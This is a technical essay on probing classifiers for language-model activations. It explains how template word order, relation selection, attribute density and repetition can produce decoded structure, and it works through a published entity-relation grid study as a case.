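# Prompt Template Confounds in Probing Studies: Does Decoded Structure Belong to the Model or the Dataset?

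## What a probe shows, and where decoded structure can come from

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher runs a set of texts through a language model, records numbers that the model computes on the way to its output, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of each text from those numbers. When the probe predicts well on texts outside its training data, the researcher often concludes that the language model represents the property. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word vectors. Researchers have since applied it to grammar, factual truth and much else.

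The texts in probing studies usually come from a few templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills with different words. A probe can then succeed because of the templates' wording, and whether this has happened cannot be determined from its score alone.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model given the sentence "Eric was born in Paris" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each word is one token. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. In models of this kind, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at "Paris" depends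 on "Eric was born in Paris" and not on any text that follows.

We can lengthen the sentence to "Eric was born in Paris and works in Rome" and replace the names with slots to get the prompt template "[person] was born in [city] and works in [city]". With a hundred first names and fifty cities, the template yields 245,000 different prompts if the two cities always differ, all with the same wording outside the slots.

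Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model distinguishes birthplaces from workplaces. They record the activation h at every city token and label it +1 for a birthplace and −1 for a workplace. A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, and predicts "birthplace" when the result is positive. Logistic regression, the usual training method, turns that result into a probability and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

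A simpler method, the difference of means, needs no training. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) average the activations for each label and subtract one average from the other, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The resulting direction can differ from a trained probe's weights, because a probe can gain accuracy by subtracting noise. In brain imaging, for example, *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) shows that a spot carrying no information about the stimulus can receive a large weight because it shares noise with an informative neighbour. Probe weights were also less stable in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.99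 for the difference of means.

Three scores recur in this literature.

- Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. It means little without a comparison: 90% is poor if 95% of the examples have the same label.
- R² applies to numerical labels. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula, R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the average label. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, then R² = 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. Always guessing the average gives 0.
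- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. It ignores the threshold. If a new template pushes every score up, so that positives score 5 and 6 and negatives 3 and 4 against a threshold of 0, AUROC is a perfect 1 while accuracy falls to 50%.

### The inference, premise by premise

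Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model and the data used to train the probe. The usual conclusion, such as "the model represents birthplaces", is only about the model. To reach it, a researcher has to infer from the label being decodable that the activations contain it, then that the model represents it, and finally that the finding holds beyond the prompts tested.

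Showing that a concept is decodable requires testing the probe on examples it was not trained on. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "building" and "dog", on activations from an image-recognition network. Each probe was trained on 100 images, with activations of far more than 100 dimensions, and all 148 probes separated their training images perfectly. Their accuracy on new images averaged 81%. In a templated dataset, even new examples may be a weak test, because a new example can change the name in a sentence and leave the rest the same.

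Concluding that the activations contain a property requires some assurance that the probe did not compute the property itself. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes how a non-linear probe can mislead by computing a complex feature from simpler ones, when the model may represent only the simpler ones. This is one reason to prefer linear probes and to use control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels.

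Saying that a model represents a property claims more than that a probe can decode it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, draws three conditions from the philosophy of representation. The activation must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to succeed at its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, a model that had mistakenly coded Paris as Eric's workplace should go on to answer that Eric works in Paris. A probe tests only the first condition. A model may not use a property even when a probe decodes it almost perfectly. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered, with high accuracy, properties that the model's task did not require. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this among the main weaknesses of probing, since later layers may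 never use what a probe finds. Testing for use requires interventions, which change the activations while the model runs.

The last step requires prompts that vary in ways that should not matter to the claim. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict language learners' proficiency. On texts from the same collections as the training data, the middle layers of larger models gave the best predictions, as expected. On other collections, accuracy fell and the best-performing model changed irregularly from layer to layer, so the test could not show which model represented proficiency best.

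### Four sources of a good score

Decoded structure can come from a variable that the model computes and uses. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to track that the subject is plural. A probe that decodes the subject's number may be reading the same variable that the model uses to choose the verb. One reason to expect such variables to appear as directions is that a later layer can read a direction with a single weighted sum, the same operation that a linear probe performs.

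A probe may decode a surface cue that the activations carry along. In the template above, the birthplace is always the fifth token and the workplace always the ninth, so a probe could separate them without error using only whether a token comes early or late. Marks and Tegmark discuss a subtler cue in their true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". The true statements pair closely associated words, such as "Beijing" and "China", so a direction that represents close association would look like one that represents truth. On these statements, the text's probability under Llama 2 70B correlated with truth at 0.85. When they inserted "not", the correlation was −0.63.

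Cues of this kind can account for most of a probe's score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", collected 50 images without a horse that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to recognise those, with no horses in its training data. On real examples, such probes averaged 74%, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two kinds also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting. Backgrounds vary freely in images, but a template fixes the background of every example, so a cue is more likely to track the label perfectly.

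**Fitting by the probe.** When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Testing on held-out examples exposes this overfitting, but a probe can still pass that test by combining a rich enough set of features into a property the network never learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables with an R² near 1, as it did from a trained network. However, the two variables accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the random network's features, compared with 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. A high R² therefore does not show whether a property accounts for most of the variation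 in the activations or only a small part of it.

**The labels or the projection can impose a geometry.** In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) number the entities and relations in a text in order of appearance. In "Eric was born in Paris and works in Rome. Anna was born in Oslo and works in Lima", Paris gets the label (1,1), Rome (1,2), Oslo (2,1) and Lima (2,2). They then apply partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions along which activations and labels vary together most. The fit is nearly perfect, and a plot of the activations along the top two directions looks like a grid, with a cell for each label.

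But the labels already form a grid. If a regression on two directions predicts both numbers accurately, its predictions must fall near (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), and the plotted points can differ from that pattern only by stretching, rotation or slanting. Even the order along an axis may come from the numbering. If the averages of three groups of activations form a triangle, they can line up as 1, 2, 3 along one direction and as 2, 1, 3 along another. A method that is given the labels will find whichever order they specify. The same holds for many more groups in thousands of dimensions.

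The accurate fit is still evidence about the activations, since it could have failed. It supports the claim that the groups are separable, but their arrangement needs other evidence. Principal component analysis is a stricter test of the arrangement because it picks the directions of greatest variation without seeing any labels, so a grid in its plots would have to come from the activations themselves.

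### Why "model or dataset" is not a simple choice

It is tempting to ask whether decoded structure belongs to the model or to the dataset, as though finding it in one place ruled out the other. Information theory shows why the question does not work in that form. Let X be the input text, Y the label and H the activations. Mutual information, written I(Y;H), measures how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about Y. A deterministic model computes H from X alone, so anyone who has the text can obtain the activations by running the model. Whatever H reveals about Y, X reveals too:

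I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised this point as an objection to probing in general. They also argued that the activations contain as much information as the text if no two texts produce the same activations, because the text could then in principle be recovered from them. They considered this a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved it for standard left-to-right models. They showed that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token, both before and after training. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts without finding a match, and their algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small without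 an error.

This means that asking whether the activations contain the label tells us almost nothing for templated data. In the example, the words before each city determine whether it is a birthplace. The text therefore contains the full one bit of information needed to distinguish two equally common labels, and so do the activations at the city token, whether the model is good, bad or untrained. Even if a probe fails, the information may still be there.

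Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe's performance sets only a lower bound on the information present, so researchers should use the best-performing probe, however complex, to get the tightest bound. Advocates of simple probes want to know whether the information is in a form that later layers can readily use, and a powerful probe is poorly suited to testing that. Each position is sound for its own question. But the amount of information is already known to match that of the text, so the form is what is worth measuring, and Pimentel and colleagues also conclude by recommending that research turn to "ease of extraction".

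The structure in a model's activations is always connected to the structure in the dataset, since the model has only the text to work from. The model can add a particular code, such as one direction that marks birthplaces wherever they occur. Two results would show that it has done so. First, the same code should recur when the template changes, so that a probe trained on "[person] was born in [city]" also works on "[city] is where [person] came into the world". Second, the model should use the code, so that altering it changes the model's output about a person's birthplace.

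### A template confound in two features

A small model makes the problem exact. Add a second template, "[person] works in [city] and was born in [city]", which reverses the order. Let Y be +1 for a birthplace and −1 for a workplace, and let A be +1 for the first city in the sentence and −1 for the second. The correlation between them, ρ, depends only on the mix of templates. If 90% of the prompts put the birthplace first, A equals Y in 90% of cases and ρ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Now write the activation as a sum of a concept term and a cue term:

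h = (Y + noise)·u + γ·(A + noise)·v

Here u and v are orthogonal directions, and γ is the strength of the cue. A is a template confound for Y when it correlates with Y across the prompts (ρ ≠ 0) and the activations encode it (γ ≠ 0). Both conditions can hold whether or not the model has the concept.

Let the noise on the concept have variance σ² and the noise on the cue have variance τ². The linear probe with the smallest squared error then gives the two terms, each measured in its own units, these weights:

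concept: (1 + τ² − ρ²) / D  
cue: ρσ² / D  
where D = (1 + σ²)(1 + τ²) − ρ²

Word order is a definite fact about a sentence, so we set τ² = 0. We assume the concept is noisy, with σ² = 1. These values give the following weights and accuracies.

| Birthplace first | ρ | Weight on concept | Weight on cue | Accuracy, same mix | Accuracy, 50:50 mix | Accuracy, same mix, model without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
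| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 87% | 79% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 91% | 56% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The concept term is the same in every row, and a probe that used only that term would always score 84%. As ρ grows, the cue becomes the more reliable predictor and the probe shifts weight to it. The probe's score on prompts of the same kind improves, but it gets worse at detecting birthplaces. By ρ = 0.9, the probe scores 95% whether or not the model distinguishes birthplaces from workplaces.

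The difference-of-means direction also picks up the cue. In this model it equals 2(u + ργv), so the cue's contribution is proportional to both its correlation with the label and its strength. With ρ = 0.8 and γ = 5, the cue contributes four times as much as the concept.

Cue strength also matters for trained probes, most of which penalize large weights. A strong cue needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so the penalty does little to discourage the probe from using it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated this case with γ = 5, a cue that matched the label in 90% of the training examples, and very little noise on either term. The ordinary probe relied on the cue. They also tested whitening the activations first, which rescales them so that every direction has equal variance. This gave nearly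 perfect accuracy on test data where cue and label were unrelated, as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples.

Whitening works well only when the concept term has little noise. Holstege and colleagues derive limiting weights for a whitened probe that match the formula above with σ² = τ². At ρ = 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.01, as in their simulation, the weights are 0.97 on the concept and 0.02 on the cue. At a variance of 1, they are 0.40 and 0.24, so whitening leaves much of the confound in place.

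A probe can use the cue even when the concept alone is enough to classify every example correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study this case for the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, which unpenalised logistic regression also converges to on such data. If the cue correctly sorts the examples nearest the boundary, tilting the probe slightly towards the cue widens the gap, so the trained probe gives the cue some weight even though this doesn't improve accuracy.

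With a single template, ρ is exactly 1, and the cue and the label are the same column of numbers. We then can't determine from the labels which of the two a probe has found, whatever probe, penalty or rescaling we use. To separate them, we need prompts in which the workplace comes first.

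## Word order, repetition, attribute density and relational selection

Swapping two cities is enough to break the confound in a one-sentence template. Many probing studies use longer texts that state several facts about several people or objects, and these give a probe more cues to choose from. For example:

"Eric was born in Paris, lives in Rome, loves Oslo and dislikes Lima. Anna was born in Cairo, lives in Quito, loves Delhi and dislikes Perth. Ivan was born in Tokyo, lives in Miami, loves Dublin and dislikes Boston."

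The text has three entities and four relations. Numbered as before, Oslo has entity index e = 1 and relation index r = 3. Four properties of a text like this affect what a probe can find.

- Word order is the order in which the text states its attributes. We measure it by an attribute's place p, which is 1 for the first attribute in the text, 2 for the second, and so on.
- Relational selection is the choice of which relations the text states for which entity.
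- Attribute density is the number of entity-relation pairs that the text fills, divided by the number possible. Here it is 12/12.
- Repetition is the reuse of the same relations in the same order for each entity.

Dai and colleagues use the last three terms to describe how the texts in their grid study vary, but they don't define them formally, so these are working definitions.

### Word order

When every entity has the same four relations in the same order, the place of an attribute follows from its two indices:

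p = 4(e − 1) + r

| | born in (r = 1) | lives in (r = 2) | loves (r = 3) | dislikes (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric (e = 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Anna (e = 2) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ivan (e = 3) | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Suppose a model keeps no record of entities or relations and its activations carry only p, as a single number. To see how well a linear probe would do, we need three variances. The entity index takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so its variance is 2/3. The relation index takes the values 1 to 4, so its variance is 1.25. Every entity occurs with every relation, so the two indices are uncorrelated and the variance of p is 16 × 2/3 + 1.25 = 11.92. The R² of a straight-line prediction is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

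R² for e: (4 × 2/3)² / (2/3 × 11.92) = 10.67 / 11.92 = 0.90  
R² for r: 1.25² / (1.25 × 11.92) = 1.25 / 11.92 = 0.10

So a model that only counts attributes would appear to represent entities very well and relations hardly at all. The average of the two scores would be 0.50.

The example also gives each entity one sentence, so a sentence counter s equals e. Subtracting the number of attributes in earlier sentences from p gives the relation index, r = p − 4(s − 1). Both formulas are weighted sums, so a linear probe with access to p and s predicts both indices with an R² of exactly 1. The plotted predictions form a perfect three-by-four grid, even if the model has only counted attributes and full stops.

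The figure of 0.10 for relations may also be too low for a model that has only p, because models need not store a count as a single number. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variation, even though a linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985.

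A linear probe can predict more from a curve, because each dimension is a different function of the count. If the activations contained a sine and a cosine that repeat every four places, those two would predict r with an R² of 0.80. If each of the twelve places had its own direction, a linear probe could predict any label that depends on place, including both indices, without error. How much a probe can predict from place therefore depends on how the model encodes it, and 0.10 is the result for the simplest case.

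There is good evidence that probes can recover an item's position from a model's activations. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, gave small language models lists of 20 objects in boxes and trained linear probes on the activations at the 20 answer tokens. In a model that encoded position at every layer in the standard way, the probe identified an item's place in the list 94.8% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In a model that encoded position only in layers limited to the most recent 128 tokens, accuracy was 82.7%. A probe for the object paired with each box scored about 99% in both models. The strength of the word-order cue thus varies with a model's architecture, even when the texts are the same.

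Researchers have separated an item's place in a list from its token position. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and found a direction in Llama 2 7B along which the boxes lined up by order of mention. Putting filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text moved every box to a later token but barely changed its position along that direction. This rules out token position as an explanation but not place in the list, because the filler doesn't change the order of the boxes.

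In the same study's second control, the researchers repeated an early sentence so that the second distinct box in one text and the third distinct box in another appeared at the same token position, after the same number of statements. The two still separated along the direction. Moving a box's activation along it also changed the model's answer about what Box Z contained from the coffee to the stone. The model therefore uses the order code in these lists, and the code seems to follow the number of distinct entities more closely than the number of statements. However, the code may be less clear in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it easily distinguished the first and last of 20 entities, while those in the middle overlapped.

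These lists state one fact per entity, so they give some evidence for an entity index but none for a separate relation index. In the twelve-attribute text, only the relation index needs p and s together.

Brain decoding is an extreme example of how much a decoder can gain from the arrangement of its input. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that identify the words a person is hearing from electrical or magnetic recordings of the brain. The systems cut the recording into three-second windows, each aligned to the true start of a word, so the amount of overlap between neighbouring windows reveals how long each word lasted.

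Zhang and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with random noise but kept the timing. On a test with 50 candidate words, the correct word was among the decoder's top ten 63.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% for real recordings. When they instead filled each window with a single number, the duration of the word, the average across two decoders was 60.9%. With the same constant in every window, it was 21.6%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Almost all of the score therefore came from how the researchers had divided the input into windows. These decoders received no brain data, whereas a language model does process the text, but in both cases a decoder could score highly using only the layout of the input.

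### Relational selection

A text need not state every relation for every entity. For example, it might state only Eric's birthplace (e1r1), Anna's home (e2r2), and the cities that Ivan loves (e3r3) and dislikes (e3r4).

| Place p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity index e | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Relation index r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The relation index now equals the place, so a probe that decodes p predicts r perfectly. The relation index also determines the entity, because relation 1 always belongs to Eric, relation 2 to Anna, and relations 3 and 4 to Ivan. Even a linear fit of e from r has an R² of 0.89. Any information a probe decodes about the relation therefore helps it predict the entity, and no probe trained on these texts can show that a model has two separate codes. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the entity index is redundant here.

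The selection hides structure as well as creating it. Even if a model used one direction for entities and another for relations, we couldn't tell them apart from its activations on these four facts, because each relation appears with only one entity.

A text with six facts can do better. Take e1r1, e1r2, e2r1, e2r3, e3r2 and e3r4.

| Place p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
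| Entity index e | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Relation index r | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Relations 1 and 2 now occur with two entities each. The mean of p is 3.5 and the mean of r is 13/6, or 2.17. To find how well p predicts r, we add up the squared deviations from those means, and the products of the deviations:

Σ(p − 3.5)² = 17.5  
Σ(r − 2.17)² = 35 − 13²/6 = 6.83  
Σ(p − 3.5)(r − 2.17) = 54 − 21 × 13/6 = 8.5  
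R² = 8.5² / (17.5 × 6.83) = 0.60

The same calculation for the entity index gives 8² / (17.5 × 4) = 0.91. Place alone still explains most of the variance in both labels, but its R² for the relation index has fallen from 1 to 0.60.

Adding the sentence counter s raises the R² again. With two attributes per sentence, p and s together give the place within the sentence, q = p − 2(s − 1), which runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. Since s and q are uncorrelated, their R² values for predicting r add. The R² is 3² / (4 × 6.83) = 0.33 for s and 2.5² / (1.5 × 6.83) = 0.61 for q, for a total of 0.94. A probe on texts with this pattern would need an R² well above 0.94 to count against the explanation that the model tracks places and sentences.

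The 0.33 comes from numbering relations by first appearance, which means that relation 4 can't occur until relations 1, 2 and 3 have all appeared. If the first entity doesn't have all four relations, the high numbers tend to go to later entities, so the two indices become correlated. The full twelve-attribute text avoids this because Eric's sentence introduces every relation.

### Attribute density

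The three texts discussed so far fill 4, 6 and 12 of the 12 possible pairs, so their densities are 33%, 50% and 100%. Density limits what relational selection can achieve. If a text has four facts and uses all four relations, each relation appears exactly once. The relation then determines the entity, and the two indices cannot be separated, whichever pairs the researcher picks.

The next requirement is stricter. To call the activations a grid, we need more than two labels that differ. In a grid, the step from "born in" to "lives in" is the same for Eric as for Anna. If h(e,r) is the average activation for a pair, this means

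h(1,2) − h(1,1) = h(2,2) − h(2,1)

We can check the equation only if the texts state both relations for both people. In the six-fact text, Eric has relations 1 and 2, Anna has 1 and 3, and Ivan has 2 and 4. No two people share two relations, so we have no step to compare. In fact, a grid would fit any six averages exactly. It models each average as the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, which takes seven vectors for three entities and four relations. One is redundant, since adding a constant vector to all the entities and subtracting it from all the relations changes none of the sums. That leaves six free vectors to fit six averages.

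With twelve pairs there are still only six free vectors, which leaves six equations to test whether the averages form a grid. If these equations hold, the researcher has learned something about the activations.

| Filled pairs | Density | R² of e from r | R² of e from p | R² of r from p | R² of r from p and s | Equations left to test a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
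| 6 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6 |

Estimating separate entity and relation vectors requires at least six pairs, but six pairs aren't always enough. Suppose Eric and Anna both have relations 1 and 2, while Ivan has relations 3 and 4. We can compare how activations change from relation 1 to relation 2 for Eric and for Anna. But Ivan shares no relation with either of them, so whatever is distinctive about his activations could come from him or from his relations.

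The table also shows a trade-off between the full text and the six-fact text, so neither is sufficient alone. The full text is the best one for testing a grid and the only one in which the two indices are uncorrelated, but it is so regular that place and a sentence counter predict both indices perfectly. In the six-fact text they no longer do, but that text can't be used to test the grid.

Combining texts with different attribute densities helps distinguish an entity code from position, because it changes the position of each pair. The city that Ivan dislikes is the twelfth attribute in the full text and the sixth in the six-fact text. A probe that had learned to predict the entity index from position in the full text would use the formula 0.545 + 0.224p, where p is the attribute's position. For the twelfth attribute the formula gives 3.2, close to Ivan's index of 3, but for the sixth it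 gives 1.9, which is closest to Anna's index. Over all six attributes of the shorter text, the formula's R² is 0.00, compared with 0.90 on the full text. A probe that had found a real entity code would have no reason to fail this way.

### Repetition

Each sentence in the full text gives a birthplace, a home, a loved city and a disliked city, in that order. Rome is therefore an attribute of the second relation that the text introduced, the second attribute in its sentence, and the attribute that follows "lives in". The same is true of Quito and Miami. A probe's prediction of "r = 2" for all three cities may be based on any of these facts, and its score will be the same.

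We can distinguish the descriptions by reversing the order of the relations in the second sentence: "Eric was born in Paris and lives in Rome. Anna lives in Quito and was born in Cairo." Quito belongs to the second relation introduced but is the first attribute in its sentence. Its activation should resemble Rome's if the model encodes relations, or Paris's if it encodes position within the sentence.

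We can also calculate how much shuffling helps. If we randomly shuffle the relations for the second and third entities of the full text, the first entity must keep its order because its sentence defines the numbering. The place within the sentence then still equals the relation index for a third of the attributes and is unrelated to it for the rest. The correlation falls to 1/3, so the R² falls from 1 to 1/9, or 0.11. Since the sentence counter is unrelated to r in the full text, 0.11 is also the highest R² that a linear prediction from p and s can achieve.

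A dataset needs to shuffle the relations within each text and also vary which relation is introduced first from one text to the next, because the two kinds of variation remove different confounds. Shuffling only within a text leaves the verb as a cue. If "born in" is the first relation introduced in every text, a probe can still predict r = 1 whenever it detects a birthplace. If the order instead varies only between texts, and every entity within a text repeats it, the verb is useless for predicting r, but the place within the sentence predicts it perfectly.

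### Word repetition

Repetition, as defined above, concerns the plan of a text. Word repetition is the reuse of a single word, and it can occur without a repeated plan, as in a list of "apple" ten times. But a repeated plan always repeats some words. In the example, "born in" occurs once for each person, so counting its occurrences up to any birthplace gives the entity index there.

Models seem to carry counts that a probe could use. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" appeared in a list. Llama 3.2 1B answered "8" when the correct answer was 10. Yet a linear probe on the activations at the last token recovered the number of copies with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the right count but a later layer overwrites it.

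The result is itself confounded, because the number of copies of the word determined the position of the last token. The probe was trained on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 copies, and each extra copy made the prompt one token longer. A model that encodes only position would therefore give the same R². *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) offers evidence for a real counter. It found a readable count at every depth in six models, and shifting that count at the list items changed the answer in three of them but not in the other three.

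The effect of word repetition on a model also depends on where in the prompt the researcher measures it. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put up to 30 copies of a noun at the start of a prompt and measured the probability that the model would produce the noun again. Wang calls these tests probes, but they measure the model's output and involve no trained classifier. Both conditions begin with the same copies. In the adjacent condition, the prediction comes right after them. In the displaced condition, it comes after a full stop and the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

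Right after the block, extra copies raised the word's probability until it levelled off at about 20 copies. One clause later (the displaced condition), the probability typically rose over the first few copies and then fell. In Qwen2.5 14B it peaked at 0.223 with 3 copies and fell to 0.065 with 30. Wang tested the displaced condition on 13 models, with 182 to 258 nouns per model, and measured the drop for each noun as the share of its peak probability lost by 30 copies. The average drop ranged from 14% in SmolLM2 1.7B to 73% in Qwen2.5 14B. The average drop was above zero in all 65 combinations of the 13 models and five sentence openings, and in all 42 combinations tested in Spanish, Chinese, German and French.

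Those two perfect records are weaker evidence than they look. Wang takes each noun's peak over 1 to 30 copies, including 30 itself, so the drop can be zero but never negative. If the curves only fluctuated randomly, some nouns would still peak early by chance, and the average drop would be positive. The drop isn't always large either, and was 0.1% in a two-layer BERT model. The curves averaged over nouns are a fairer test, and they show that the decline is common but depends on the model and the sentence. With the main sentence opening, 12 of the 13 average curves fell before reaching 30 copies, as did 30 of 42 in the other languages. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average curve fell for only one of the five English openings.

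Wang also tested whether the block had to contain the word itself. In four models, replacing the 30 copies with random nouns, with 30 copies of "table" or with nothing reduced the word's probability to about 0.001 or less. Related words raised it only slightly, to between 0.012 and 0.031. These results show that the word's presence matters, but they don't explain why 30 copies can be worse than 3, since the replacement blocks contained no copies. A smaller test, in which the prompt stated the word once before the block, is more relevant. In three of the four models, the word's probability still rose and then fell by 6% to 14% as copies were added, while blocks of random nouns or "table" did not produce this pattern.

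The adjacent condition covered only three of the 13 models, so the contrast between the two positions has less support than the decline itself. Still, in those three models the same block had different effects at two points one clause apart. This is a reason for activation studies to keep the distance between the repeated words and the probed token the same for every label. If one template ends right after the repeated words and another adds a clause, a probe may separate them by that distance alone. It is also a reason to record activations at more than one token, since an effect of repetition at one position may be weaker or reversed at another.

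## A worked case: the entity-relation grid

In the grid study, which appeared in April 2026 and at the ACL conference that July, Dai and colleagues claim that a language model stores the facts of a text in something like a table. Each attribute sits in a cell with an entity index and a relation index, and the model answers a question by looking up the right cell. They varied their texts in several ways to check the result and concluded that the structure "does not arise from a particular template design". *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) already cites the grid as evidence that relations have an organised geometry in hidden states. Dai and colleagues' checks rule out some simple explanations, but they don't support such a general conclusion about templates.

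### How the study finds the grid

Each text has three entities, four relations and twelve attributes, like the full example in the previous section. There are five domains:

- cities where people were born, live, love or dislike
- countries that make, design, import or ban a product
- jobs that people have, dream of, used to have or dislike
- objects that people created, bought, sold or like best
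- people who are someone's spouse, child, teacher or boss

For each text, a program filled a table with one-token words drawn from fixed lists, such as 47 first names and 20 cities. It then turned the table into template sentences, which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote as a short story. This produced 1,000 stories per domain. The rewriting varies the phrasing more than the layout. In the printed examples of the main dataset, the first entity's relations always come in the template's order, so r = 1 means a birthplace in the city domain.

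Dai and colleagues ran the stories through Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and recorded the activation at each attribute. They then used partial least squares to predict both indices. With y = (e, r), the method first finds a direction w in activation space and a weighted sum c of the two labels that vary together as much as possible:

maximise cov(w·h, c·y), where w and c have length 1

After finding a direction, partial least squares regression removes what that direction accounts for and searches again. After k rounds, an ordinary regression predicts the labels from the k projections. Principal component analysis may need many more directions to reach the ones that help predict the labels. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* illustrates this for numerical facts.

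In both models, a few directions were enough for the near-perfect fit. The fit was best in the middle layers, around layer 15, and worse at layers 5 and 25.

These main scores are probably in-sample. In a shorter version of the study from March 2026, Dai and colleagues call them "goodness of fit" and mention no separate test stories. By contrast, Enouen and Galhotra trained their list-position probe on 1,000 prompts, scored it on another 1,000, and redrew both sets eight times.

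However, overfitting is unlikely to explain the result. As a control, Dai and colleagues fitted the same regression to random indices. With 12,000 attribute tokens and 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted linear regression on independent random labels would reach an in-sample R² of only about 4,096/12,000 = 0.34. But random labels have no connection with word order either, so this control can't distinguish an entity code from a count of attributes.

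Another control replaced the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 with other increasing sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27. The regression predicted these almost as well, and Dai and colleagues infer that the activations preserve the order of the cells. A scrambled sequence such as 2, 4, 1, 3 would have been a better comparison, because a regression with enough directions can put separable groups in any order.

### Deleted, shuffled and delayed facts

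To test whether the relation index reflects "surface-level token order", Dai and colleagues changed the sentences about the second and third entities and left those about the first unchanged. They deleted some attributes in one version and shuffled the order in another. They then fitted a projection with 15 directions on one version and used it to predict the indices in another. R² was around 0.8 across the conditions. The texts used for scoring were not used in the fit, although the printed versions reuse the same people and cities in the same cells.

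We can compare the reported R² of 0.8 with that of a probe that uses only layout, predicting the entity index from the sentence number and the relation index from the position within the sentence. We assume that the reported R² is the average for the two indices, which is the default in scikit-learn, the library the study used.

In the printed example of deletion, Eric's second and fourth cities disappear. His remaining cities have relation indices 1 and 3 but occupy places 1 and 2. If the third person's second and fourth cities also disappear, the layout probe gets the entity index right every time and predicts the relation index with an R² of 1 − 2/9.5 = 0.79. The average of the two scores is 0.89, which is higher than the reported score, so the deletion test isn't evidence against layout.

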